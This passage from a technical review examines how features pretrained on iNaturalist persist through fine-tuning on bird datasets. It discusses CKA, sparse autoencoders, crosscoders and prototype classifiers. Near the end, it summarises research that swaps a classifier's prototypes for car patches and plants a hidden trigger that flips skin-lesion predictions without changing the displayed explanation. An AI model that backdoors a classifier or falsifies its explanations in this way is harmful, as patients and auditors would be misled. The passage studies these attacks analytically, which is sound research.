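| Wilderness | Modified land | −35.3 |
| Modified land | Wilderness | −11.3 |
| City Nature Challenge | Rest of the year | −17.9 |
| Rest of the year | City Nature Challenge | +1.9 |
| Casual observers | Engaged observers | −23.1 |
| Engaged observers | Casual observers | +4.9 |
| California | British Columbia | −29.1 |
| British Columbia | California | −29.1 |

These numbers don't isolate the effect of false cues, because the groups contain different proportions of each species and some are much larger than others. Engaged observers, for example, supplied about 3.5 times as many confirmed photographs as casual observers did. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use their method to attribute a change in accuracy to a particular bias.

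They also tested the effect of having uneven numbers of images per species. Limiting each species to 300 training images lowered accuracy on the most common species from 70.9% to 55.0% and raised it on rare species only from 24.7% to 26.6%. Removing photographs of common plants does little to develop features for rare ones.

All these networks started from ImageNet weights and trained on iNaturalist as the target. The experiments therefore show what a network can learn from iNaturalist photographs, but not what it would then carry over to CUB.

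Habitat is the most plausible false cue for birds, and bird classifiers do respond to it. In *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification*, Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen (2023) tested a ResNet-50 that was 86.81% accurate on CUB. Accuracy fell to 76.08% when they replaced the background with black. When they erased the bird and filled the gap with plausible scenery, accuracy was 5.51%, still about 11 times the 0.5% expected from guessing. Some of the drop on black backgrounds must come from their unfamiliarity, since training with birds pasted onto unsuitable habitats raised black-background accuracy to 78.94%.

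The study did not compare source datasets, so this reliance on background could come from the source, from CUB or from both. Habitat is spurious here because it isn't part of what a species name means, but it often helps identify a bird, and birdwatchers use it too. Relying on it becomes harmful when a bird appears somewhere unusual.

No one appears to have published a measurement of whether habitat, region, season or camera distance cues learned from iNaturalist persist after fine-tuning on another dataset. For habitat, an experimenter could build two iNaturalist sources with the same birds, one with the original backgrounds and one with backgrounds shuffled between species, then fine-tune a network from each on the same CUB images and test both on birds pasted into unfamiliar habitats. If the network from the original source lost more accuracy, it would have inherited a reliance on habitat.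 Background labels would make such tests easier, and Van Horn and colleagues planned in 2017 to add habitat tags to iNaturalist. If a classifier is used to label the backgrounds, the animal should be removed from the images first. *Image background assessment as a novel technique for insect microhabitat identification* (2023) describes cutting insects out of photographs because a network could otherwise infer the habitat from the species.

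The closest direct test of a fine-grained source measured how well networks handle new locations in general. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on ImageNet or iNaturalist 2017 and fine-tuned them on about 130,000 pictures of 182 animal species from automatic wildlife cameras. They then tested the networks on new pictures from the same cameras and from cameras the networks had never seen. A network that had learned to recognise a species by the scenery around one camera should do much worse on pictures from the unseen cameras.

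To separate this from general ability, the researchers compared networks with similar scores on the familiar cameras. On the unseen cameras, networks pretrained on iNaturalist did about as well as networks pretrained on ImageNet, and both did better than networks trained from scratch. The two sources also gave similar results when the researchers cut each to 150,000 images with equal numbers per category. So iNaturalist's uneven number of images per category and its photographers' habits did not make the networks noticeably more dependent on familiar places, and pretraining on it reduced that dependence overall.

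Pretraining had a similar effect on position bias, the tendency to use an object's place in the frame as a clue. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that ImageNet weights passed on some of this bias, but fine-tuned networks ended up with slightly less of it than networks trained from scratch on the target data. However, the camera experiment measured performance across many species, so it could have missed a false cue that affected only a few of them.

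## How far fine-tuning changes inherited features

In the previous section's experiments, fine-tuning removed a bias towards yellow squares once the target images contained random squares, but it hardly changed an attention head that favoured the corners of X-rays. Persistence varies from feature to feature, so researchers have to measure it. A feature can stay the same, become stronger or weaker, move to another direction in the layer's activations, or disappear. With some measurement methods, researchers can't distinguish a feature that has moved from one that has disappeared.

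### Comparing whole layers

The most common instrument gives one number for a whole layer. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, the measure that Neyshabur and colleagues applied to their clipart networks, became popular after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Let $X$ hold a layer's activations before fine-tuning, with one row per image and one column per unit, and let $Y$ hold the same layer's activations for the same images afterwards. After subtracting each column's average,

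$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when units in the two networks rise and fall together across the images. CKA is also the cosine of the angle between the two networks' lists of similarities between images, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains.

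Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten copies of a small network, each trained from different random weights. A layer in one copy should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another copy. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most about 15% for several older measures.

CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling. If fine-tuning rotated all the activations together, CKA would stay at 1, even though the old head would no longer give sensible scores. CKA also gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, body shape with variance 10 and wing bars with variance 1. If fine-tuning replaces the wing bars with an unrelated feature of equal variance, CKA is 100/101, or 0.99. If it replaces body shape in the same way and keeps the wing bars, CKA is 1/101, or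 0.01. CKA is therefore a poor measure of whether a low-variance feature survived fine-tuning.

In *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas fine-tuned three ImageNet networks on scenes, animals and fruit, and compared each network with its source throughout training. They used two similarity measures other than CKA, citing several studies that question its reliability. When the target was unlike ImageNet, similarity fell even in the early stages. However, they used a learning rate ten times higher for the fruit pictures, which have artificial white backgrounds, than for the other datasets, so some of the change on fruit may come from larger training steps rather than from the images.

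### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Sharma used to find window features in an aircraft classifier, can follow single features. Let $r$ be the $d$ activations of a layer for one image. The autoencoder computes

$$s=\mathrm{TopK}(W_e r),\qquad \tilde r=W_d s.$$

The matrix $W_e$ turns $r$ into a longer list of numbers, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. $W_d$ then rebuilds the activations as $\tilde r$, a sum of $k$ directions weighted by the numbers kept. Training makes $\tilde r$ as close to $r$ as possible. Because only a few directions can be active for any image, many of them come to match something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint.

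To measure how fine-tuning changes features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the source network, freeze it, and apply it to the same layer after fine-tuning. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues did this with CLIP's image encoder, fine-tuned on ImageNet, in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026). Two measures of this change are unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and overlap, the share of the original features that are still active.

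| Network | CKA with original | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changed activations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with the autoencoder penalty | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the autoencoder did worse than if it had output zeros for every image. Morelli and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the original concepts. But a fixed autoencoder can detect each feature only in its original direction, so it would also fail if fine-tuning had kept the features but changed their directions.

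Their accuracy results suggest that many of the concepts survived fine-tuning. They quote an earlier study's scores for an ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP encoder, tested with the original text-based head on four other datasets. It averaged 83.1%, compared with 86.7% for the original encoder. This encoder may differ from the one in the table, but an encoder that had lost four-fifths of its concepts would hardly work so well with its original head.

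The fourth row of the table shows the opposite problem. Penalising the squared change in the activations, rather than changes in the weights as L2-SP does, kept CKA at 1.00, yet a third of the active features changed. The TopK rule may explain some of these changes, since a tiny change in activations can swap two features that were almost tied for the last place in the top k.

### Constraining fine-tuning with an autoencoder

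Morelli and colleagues also used the autoencoder to control fine-tuning. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in an image's activations and $\Delta s$ the change in its autoencoder features. Their method adds two penalties to the usual loss:

$$\lambda_1\lVert\Delta r-W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{j\ \text{inactive before}}|s_j|.$$

Here $p$ is the number of features in the autoencoder, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strengths of the penalties. The first penalty discourages changes that the existing features cannot express. The second discourages activating any feature that was inactive for the same image in the original network. Since exactly $k$ features must be active, the network has to adapt mainly by changing the strengths of features that were already active. For example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After constrained fine-tuning, the pirate-ship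 and schooner features were both still active, but the pirate-ship feature had become the stronger.

The constrained network reached 82.9% on ImageNet, compared with 81.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. On four altered or harder versions of ImageNet, it averaged 64.6%, compared with 59.1%. The simple penalty on changed activations did almost as well, at 82.8% and 64.5%, so nearly all the gain came from limiting change rather than from the choice of features. The autoencoder made a larger difference on iWildCam, which contains photos from automatic wildlife cameras. It scored 38.1 on unfamiliar cameras, compared with 34.7 for the simple penalty, though its score varied by 1.6 points between runs.

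The overlap in the last row is higher partly because the researchers trained the network to keep the same features they then counted. Counting them with a second autoencoder, trained separately on the original network, would be a more independent check.

### Why a random head distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how fine-tuning can damage good features. They study a network that computes features $Bx$ from an input $x$ and multiplies them by a head $v$. For a squared loss, one small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the features of any image $x$ by

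$$2\eta\,v\sum_i e_i\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

where $x_i$ is a training image and $e_i$ is the current error on it. If $x$ is at right angles to every training image, each product $x_i\cdot x$ is zero and its features don't change at all. Meanwhile, the features of the training images move and the head adjusts to the moved features, so it no longer suits the ones that stayed behind.

For example, suppose the correct answer is $x_1+x_2$, and pretraining has produced that feature. The only training input is (1, 0), with the answer 1, and the head starts at zero. Linear probing raises the head to 1, which makes the network correct for every input. Fine-tuning in very small steps changes both the feature and the head, ending with the feature $1.27x_1+x_2$ and a head of 0.79. The prediction for (1, 0) is correct, but the prediction for (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1.

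The error grows with how much the head's weights have to change. If the correct answer were $10(x_1+x_2)$, the fine-tuned network would predict about 3.1 for (0, 1). The remedy is to train the head alone before fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the error is already zero when fine-tuning begins, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights.

Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures with networks pretrained by MoCo or CLIP. The table gives accuracy in percent.

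| Test images | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training (average of 6 datasets) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Different kind (average of 10 datasets) | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Living-17: new subtypes of familiar animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet: photographs, clipart and paintings after training on sketches | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1: a close copy of the training dataset | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

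Living-17 is the closest of these datasets to a fine-grained problem. Its bear class uses black bears and sloth bears for training and brown bears and polar bears for testing. DomainNet and two variants of ImageNet account for most of the average gap between fine-tuning and linear probing on images unlike the training images. Stopping fine-tuning early did not close the gap, even when the researchers chose the stopping point using the test images.

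Linear probing outperformed fine-tuning only when the pretrained features were good and the test images differed a lot from the training images. With an older MoCo network whose features were worse, fine-tuning reached 71% on the new subtypes in Living-17 and linear probing reached 66%. None of these networks was pretrained on iNaturalist. Features learned from iNaturalist suit birds well, so by this argument, linear probing before fine-tuning should help when a CUB classifier is tested on birds in unfamiliar settings.

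Direct measurements support the remedy, probing before fine-tuning, better than they support the theory behind it. According to the theory, features outside the training directions do not change. But on Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of the new subtypes by an average distance of 0.0167, nearly as far as the 0.0188 for the familiar subtypes. Probing first reduced these distances to 0.0009 and 0.0011, respectively.

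### When the features improve but the scores collapse

*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) reports an apparently opposite result. The study takes a network that already recognises all the categories, fine-tunes it on pictures in a new style that cover only half of them, and tests it on pictures in that style from every category. Unlike in ordinary transfer, the network keeps its old head.

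Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on sketches or artistic renditions raised its accuracy on the trained categories from 23.5% to 81.3%, but lowered its accuracy on categories absent from the fine-tuning data from 23.8% to 3.5%. To test the features without the classification head, the researchers averaged the features of held-out pictures in each category and assigned every test picture to the nearest average. The table shows the results for pictures from the absent categories.

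| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own head | 23.8% | 3.5% |
| Nearest average among all categories | 32.5% | 50.5% |
| Nearest average among absent categories only | 40.3% | 61.9% |
| Own head, with raised scores for absent categories | – | 54.0% |

The features had improved even for categories that fine-tuning never included. The errors came from the head, which scored every trained category too high. Adding one constant to the scores of all the absent categories raised their accuracy to 54.0% and overall accuracy from 43.3% to 57.1%, but lowered accuracy on the trained categories from 81.3% to 60.1%. The researchers chose the constant without any pictures of the absent categories, by hiding some of the trained categories and checking which constant balanced the hidden ones with the rest.

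One constant is enough because training mostly lowers the scores of all the absent categories together, since no training picture belongs to any of them. Their weights in the head move in nearly the same direction, so the differences between them remain. Freezing the old head to protect it was worse, because training then had to change the features to lower those scores. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in different styles, the result on the nearest-average test fell from 73.7% to 69.5%.

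The improvement did not occur on every dataset. Among the study's fine-grained targets, with CLIP as the source, the nearest-average score for absent categories rose from 77.8% to 88.3% on Oxford Pets but fell from 92.1% to 88.5% on Flowers-102. On iWildCam the score hardly changed, and the network's own head became worse even at telling the absent species apart. The iWildCam training pictures came from a short period at each camera, so the test pictures also differed in season.

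### How both results can hold

The calibration study explains its improvement with almost the same formula as Kumar and colleagues, in which an image's features move according to its similarity to the training images, measured by $x_i\cdot x$. In the distortion theory, test images can be orthogonal to the training images, so their features do not change. In the calibration study, a sketch of a category absent from training shares its style with the training sketches, so its features move with theirs. If that movement corrects for the style, the absent category benefits too. The gains were smaller when the trained categories were all animals, whose features may not move in a direction that helps with televisions or trucks.

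The two studies also start fine-tuning with different heads. Kumar and colleagues use a random head, which forces large early changes, while the calibration study uses one that already fits the features fairly well. Under the distortion argument, a head that fits better at the start should distort the features less.

The two studies also measure different things. Kumar and colleagues test the complete classifier without fitting a new head to the shifted images, so some of the lost accuracy may come from a mismatch between the head and features that are still useful. The nearest-average test removes much of that mismatch by fitting new category averages. To find out whether a feature survived, an experimenter should therefore fit a new classifier for it before and after fine-tuning, because the network's own accuracy can fall even if the feature remains. For example, a network trained on iNaturalist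 could lose the ability to name gulls after fine-tuning on other birds but still have its gull features.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two networks at once. It can recognise a feature that has moved, because it stores a separate direction for each network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the method for language models. For an input $x$, the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths $f_j(x)$ and uses it to rebuild the activations of both networks:

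$$\tilde h^{\text{before}}=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{before}}+b^{\text{before}},\qquad
\tilde h^{\text{after}}=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{after}}+b^{\text{after}}.$$

The vectors $b$ are constants. If a feature helps to rebuild only one network's activations, its direction in the other should shrink to zero. The usual label therefore depends on the lengths of the two directions:

$$R_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{after}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{before}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{after}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{before}}\rVert\right)}\right).$$

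Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if $R_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, specific to the fine-tuned network if it is above 0.9, and specific to the original if it is below 0.1. A feature with a length of 1 after fine-tuning and 0.05 before has an $R_j$ of 0.975, so it counts as specific to the fine-tuned network.

The original training method can mislabel inherited features as new in two ways. It penalises the lengths of the directions, which can shrink the original network's direction for a weak inherited feature to zero. It can also describe one inherited feature with different entries for the two networks. Minder and colleagues compared versions of Gemma 2, a small language model, from before and after training for conversation, and found that most of the features the method labelled as new had one of these problems. They detected the errors by measuring how well each supposedly new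 feature explained the original network's activations. A different training rule, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs and doesn't penalise length, largely removed the errors.

A crosscoder is more likely to overstate what the original and fine-tuned networks share when fine-tuning changes little. It has a limited number of active features, and training favours using them for patterns common to both networks. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that standard crosscoders therefore miss small changes that strongly affect behaviour. Their version reserves 80% of its features for differences and adds a loss that penalises errors in predicting the change in activations. They tested it on ten language models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts, and found features they could adjust to strengthen or suppress the new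 behaviour.

Equal lengths also don't guarantee similar directions. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small language models and found many "shared" features whose directions were nearly at right angles. They conclude that the standard method overestimates shared structure when the models differ substantially. But they trained the two models separately, and there is no reason to expect such models to store the same feature in the same direction. A fine-tuned model starts with its source's directions, so a right angle between its direction for a feature and the source's would be better evidence of a real change.

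All three crosscoder studies used language models, so applying the method to a fine-grained image network would extend it. An experimenter could train a crosscoder on an iNaturalist network before and after fine-tuning on CUB, using images from both datasets. With CUB images alone, features for fish or flowers would rarely be active, and the experimenter could not tell whether they had survived. For each bird feature labelled as shared, the experimenter would compare its directions in the two networks and check that it responds to the same property in both. They would also use a separate classifier to check the original network for each bird feature labelled as new.

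## Reading features from a fine-tuned network

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes an iNaturalist network on CUB, trains a sparse autoencoder on the result, and finds a direction that responds to pale bars on a bird's wing. It is tempting to conclude that wing bars distinguish the species in CUB. The argument runs as follows:

1. The network accurately names the species in new CUB photographs.
2. The network has a feature for wing bars.
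3. Suppressing this feature changes the network's predictions.
4. Therefore, wing bars are what distinguishes the species in CUB.

The conclusion can be false even if the first three statements are true, because those statements describe one network, while the conclusion is about a dataset that many different networks could classify equally well.

Suppose one species has wing bars and a short bill, and another has plain wings and a long bill. A classifier can identify every photograph correctly by checking only the wings or only the bill. If the source dataset taught the network about wing bars, fine-tuning will probably build on them, just as the diagonal network gave nearly all the weight to an inherited feature over an identical unused one. A different source dataset might have led to an equally accurate network that relies on bills. Two researchers examining these networks would name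 different features as the basis for classifying the same photographs.

The premises don't guarantee even the weaker conclusion that wing bars are one of the differences between the species in CUB, though it is true in this example. A network can respond to something that doesn't distinguish any of the target species, like the bird feeder in the earlier example, which affects predictions when one appears in a new photograph.

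The argument would work if any equally accurate network also relied on wing bars. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds only partly tests this, because the seeds change the new head's initial weights and the order of the images, but every run starts from the same backbone. Neyshabur and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights end up in a shared region of solutions, so agreement among ten such runs may be due to their shared starting weights rather than to CUB.

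How much the discovery should count depends on how likely it was anyway. Let $E$ be the discovery of a wing-bar feature that affects predictions, and $D$ the hypothesis that wing bars distinguish CUB's species. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid \text{not }D)}.$$

The same feature can be strong evidence in one network and weak evidence in another. As an illustration, suppose the iNaturalist network already had the feature and fine-tuning rarely removes it. The two probabilities might then be 0.95 and 0.85, a ratio of about 1.1, so finding the feature hardly changes the odds. For a network trained on CUB from random weights, they might be 0.6 and 0.05, a ratio of 12.

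### How prototype classifiers work

Prototype classifiers make the inference especially tempting because they show their features as pieces of photographs from the target dataset. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. It has a backbone with ImageNet weights, two small layers that shorten the backbone's output, a layer of prototypes and a head. On CUB, it has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in total.

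Let $z$ be the shortened list of numbers at one position of the 7 by 7 grid. A prototype $p_j$ is a list of the same length. The network finds the position that matches the prototype best and computes the score

$$s_j=\max_z\,\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The score is high for a close match and near zero for a distant one. The head then adds up the weighted scores for each species. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

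Training has three stages. In the first, the backbone and the prototypes train together. Besides the usual classification loss, one term pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes patches away from prototypes of other species. In the second, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that it can display the prototype as a piece of that photograph. In the third, only the head trains.

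Because of the replacement step, every prototype the user sees comes from a CUB photograph, whatever the network trained on before. But the backbone determines which patches count as similar, and its initial weights came from training on another dataset. A prototype displayed as a sparrow's head might match other heads by their stripes, outline or colour, and that training may have influenced which of these the network uses.

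Chen and colleagues stress that the prototypes take part in the classification, unlike explanations that researchers fit to a network afterwards. This supports the premise that the feature affects predictions, but not the claim that CUB determined which feature the network uses. The accuracy premise also holds reasonably well. With a ResNet-34 backbone and photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet scored 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for an ordinary classifier.

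*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranges the prototypes in a decision tree called ProtoTree. At each branching point, the image goes right with probability $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the prototype and the nearest patch, and left otherwise. The absence of a feature can therefore also count as evidence. For CUB, the pruned tree has about 200 prototypes, and a single prediction uses at most nine of them.

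Some prototypes show background. One tree distinguishes grey catbirds from black terns by a green leaf. Nauta and colleagues' explanation is that CUB's terns usually appear against sky or water. That is plausible, but the backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist, whose terns probably appear in similar places, so the association could have started in either dataset. Other prototypes are hard to interpret. One matched a photograph of a tree swallow because of either the bird's white chest or a curved branch.

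### When a new source looks like a better method

ProtoTree started from iNaturalist 2017 weights for CUB and from ImageNet weights for Stanford Cars. ProtoPNet started from ImageNet weights for both datasets. The table shows the accuracies that Nauta and colleagues compared.

| Target | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Difference | Source weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 79.2% | 82.2% | 3.0 points | Changed from ImageNet to iNaturalist |
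| Stanford Cars | 86.1% | 86.6% | 0.5 points | ImageNet for both |

The gain is six times as large on the dataset where the source changed, so much of it may come from iNaturalist and not from the tree. But the backbones and test photographs also differed, and the published comparison can't separate these effects. On both datasets, ProtoTree used a ResNet-50 and ProtoPNet a ResNet-34. ProtoPNet's test on CUB was also easier because Chen and colleagues cropped their test photographs to the bird, while Nauta and colleagues did not. With three other backbones, ProtoPNet lost four to six points when it used full photographs.

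Wang, Wang and Chiu (2024) provide a cleaner comparison in *MCPNet*. They proposed a classifier whose prototypes come from several layers of the network, from colours in early layers to body parts in later ones. They trained it and four competing methods on CUB with a ResNet-50, starting from each source.

| Method | ImageNet weights | iNaturalist weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
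| MCPNet | 80.15% | 86.28% | 6.13 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 76.34% | 87.63% | 11.29 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 73.42% | 85.66% | 12.24 |
| PIP-Net | 70.99% | 82.33% | 11.34 |
| ProtoTree | 18.00% | 77.22% | 59.22 |

Changing the source often mattered more than changing the method. PIP-Net pretrained on iNaturalist scored two points higher than MCPNet pretrained on ImageNet, although MCPNet was four to nine points ahead when both had the same source. The best method also depended on the source, with MCPNet leading from ImageNet and ST-ProtoPNet from iNaturalist. ST-ProtoPNet's lead is only 1.35 points, and the paper reports one score per combination. ProtoTree's scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points over five runs in the original study, so that lead could be partly chance. A five-point swing between the two methods is harder to explain by chance.

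Wang and colleagues suggest that ProtoTree is particularly sensitive to iNaturalist pretraining. ImageNet weights alone can't explain its score of 18%, because ProtoTree also started from ImageNet weights when it reached 86.6% on cars and, in Wang and colleagues' own tests, 90.6% on AWA2, a dataset of 50 animal categories.

The training settings may be responsible. For CUB, Nauta and colleagues gave most of the backbone a learning rate of 0.00001, one-twentieth of the rate they used for cars. A rate this low suits a backbone that can already tell birds apart. If Wang and colleagues kept this rate, which was chosen for a different backbone, the ImageNet backbone had little opportunity to learn what it lacked and looked far worse than it is.

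Some researchers avoid the problem by using a single source. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of measuring the similarity between a patch and a prototype. The researchers started every network from ImageNet weights and say that, unlike earlier work, they do not report results with iNaturalist weights, but they don't explain why. On CUB with a ResNet-50, averaged over three seeds, prototypes matched by the angle between vectors scored 71.7%, and the researchers' own variant scored 74.3%. An ordinary classifier scored 79.2%.

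Using one source of pretrained weights makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the ranking might change with iNaturalist weights, as it did in the MCPNet study. A shared source also doesn't make results from different papers comparable. With a DenseNet-121 backbone, ProtoPNet's original distance measure scored 33.6% in Li and colleagues' experiments and 80.2% in Chen and colleagues'. Both groups used ImageNet weights and cropped the photographs to the bird, so the 47-point difference must come from other training details.

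All these figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a ProtoPNet that starts from iNaturalist weights picks out the same parts of a bird as one that starts from ImageNet weights. Finding out would require comparing the prototypes, for instance by counting how often each network's prototypes fall on the head, wing or background.

### Prototypes as evolutionary traits

Some researchers use prototypes to look for facts about animals, not just about a dataset. In *What Do You See in Common?*, Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues (2024) built HComP-Net to find possible evolutionary traits, which are features that species share through a common ancestor. For birds, they used 190 CUB species and a published evolutionary tree with 184 branching points.

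At each branching point, the network learns ten prototypes for each branch. One term in the loss rewards a prototype for responding to every species on its branch, and another penalises it for responding to species on neighbouring branches. A separate module marks prototypes that fit only some of a branch's species, so that users can ignore them. The researchers also removed the backgrounds from the photographs, so that the network couldn't learn features of the habitat as traits of the species.

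For two pelican species, the network found a prototype on the head, which the researchers describe as a white crown. For two cormorants, it found one that they describe as the shape of the beak. They state that these descriptions are human interpretations of the highlighted regions.

The prototypes were trained using the tree, so they can't confirm that it is correct. BioCLIP's taxonomic clusters have the same circularity. But the tree doesn't specify which part of the body looks similar across the species, so a prototype that responds to the heads of both pelicans and not to those of their neighbours is some evidence of a visible similarity between the pelicans.

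Pelicans share other visible features, such as a large throat pouch, and several of them might satisfy the loss equally well. Which one the network learns may depend on the features its backbone had at the start. The paper doesn't name the source of the starting weights or compare different sources. Manogaran and colleagues trained the network from five random initialisations and got an average accuracy of 70.63% with a standard deviation of 0.18 points, but such similar scores don't show that the five networks learned the same traits.

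Even a reliable similarity may not be inherited from a common ancestor, because unrelated species can evolve the same feature separately. The researchers point out that recognising such cases takes information that HComP-Net doesn't use, such as habitat and diet. They also warn that adding more species to the tree could change the apparent traits.

Their best quantitative results are for consistency, which they score from 0 to 1 by how regularly a prototype falls on the same body part across photographs and species. After they excluded the marked prototypes, HComP-Net averaged 0.77, compared with 0.14 for HPnet, an earlier hierarchical method. They also left four species out of training and checked whether the network placed them in the right group. HComP-Net did so for 53% to 97% of the photographs, depending on the species, and HPnet for 10% to 49%. But if the backbone's source dataset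 included those four species, they were not entirely new to the network.

HComP-Net is also less accurate than an ordinary classifier with the same type of backbone (70.0% versus 84.2%). The ordinary classifier must be using information that the prototypes leave out, so a complete list of the prototypes would still omit some of what separates the species.

Manogaran and colleagues rightly call their results hypotheses. Two further experiments would strengthen or weaken them. One is to retrain the network on a tree with the species shuffled. If this produced equally consistent prototypes, the original prototypes would be little evidence of common ancestry. The other is to start from different source weights and check whether the pelican prototype still falls on the crown.

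### The same photographs in two pretrained networks

The features that sparse autoencoders find still depend on the network's training, even though the autoencoders don't restrict the network to a fixed number of prototypes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP, which learned from captioned images, with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They trained an autoencoder on each network's activations, using ImageNet photographs for both.

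One CLIP feature responded to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, these pictures activated several separate features, including one for crumpled metal.

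ImageNet has no category for Brazil, but someone who saw only the CLIP features might conclude that ImageNet's photographs fall into groups by country. The photographs contain the relevant flags and buildings, but CLIP's earlier training combined them into a single feature.

The researchers attribute the difference to language, which is plausible, but CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different collections of images. The comparison also relied on inspecting features by hand, which could miss Brazilian scenes if DINOv2 represents them through a combination of several directions. A linear probe trained to recognise such scenes would show whether the information is there.

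Stevens and colleagues also tested whether a feature affects predictions. They trained a linear classifier of bird species on CLIP's features and gave it a photograph of a blue jay. When they suppressed a feature for blue feathers, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Training the classifier did not change CLIP's weights, so the feature must have come from pretraining. Blue jays do have blue feathers, so inherited features aren't necessarily misleading.

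Both networks were general models, and neither had been fine-tuned. The study therefore shows that pretraining affects which features a researcher finds, but not how much of the difference would remain after fine-tuning on CUB.

### Birds that look like cars

A displayed prototype can mislead for reasons unrelated to pretrained weights. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) started with a trained bird classifier, a ProtoViT model, which compares images with stored prototypes using a vision transformer. They replaced each prototype with the most similar vectors they found among patches of car photographs. The resulting network classified birds with 85% accuracy, but its explanations showed pieces of cars.

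This is possible because the classifier uses only the stored vector, not the picture. Suppose a prototype is the vector (1, 0) and a patch of a car produces (0.98, 0.2). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so replacing the prototype with the patch's vector hardly changes the scores for photographs of birds, but it changes the picture shown to the user from a wing to a headlight.

In another attack, the researchers trained PIP-Net to classify skin lesions and planted a hidden trigger that changed its prediction from benign to malignant without changing the explanation it displayed.

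The pictures for an inherited feature can be a fair sample of what the network responds to, but it is a mistake to treat that response as a fact about the target dataset. In the manipulated ProtoViT, the pictures misrepresent the network itself. A network trained on CUB from random weights would be just as vulnerable to this manipulation, and comparing networks pretrained on different sources would not reveal it.

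The experiment weakens the premise that the network has a feature for wing bars. One picture of a wing isn't enough to show that such a feature exists, because the same vector might match a car's grille equally well. A better check is to look at many of the highest-scoring patches, from photographs of birds and of other things, and then alter the wing bars in a photograph to see whether the score changes.

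### Captions, labels and attribution maps

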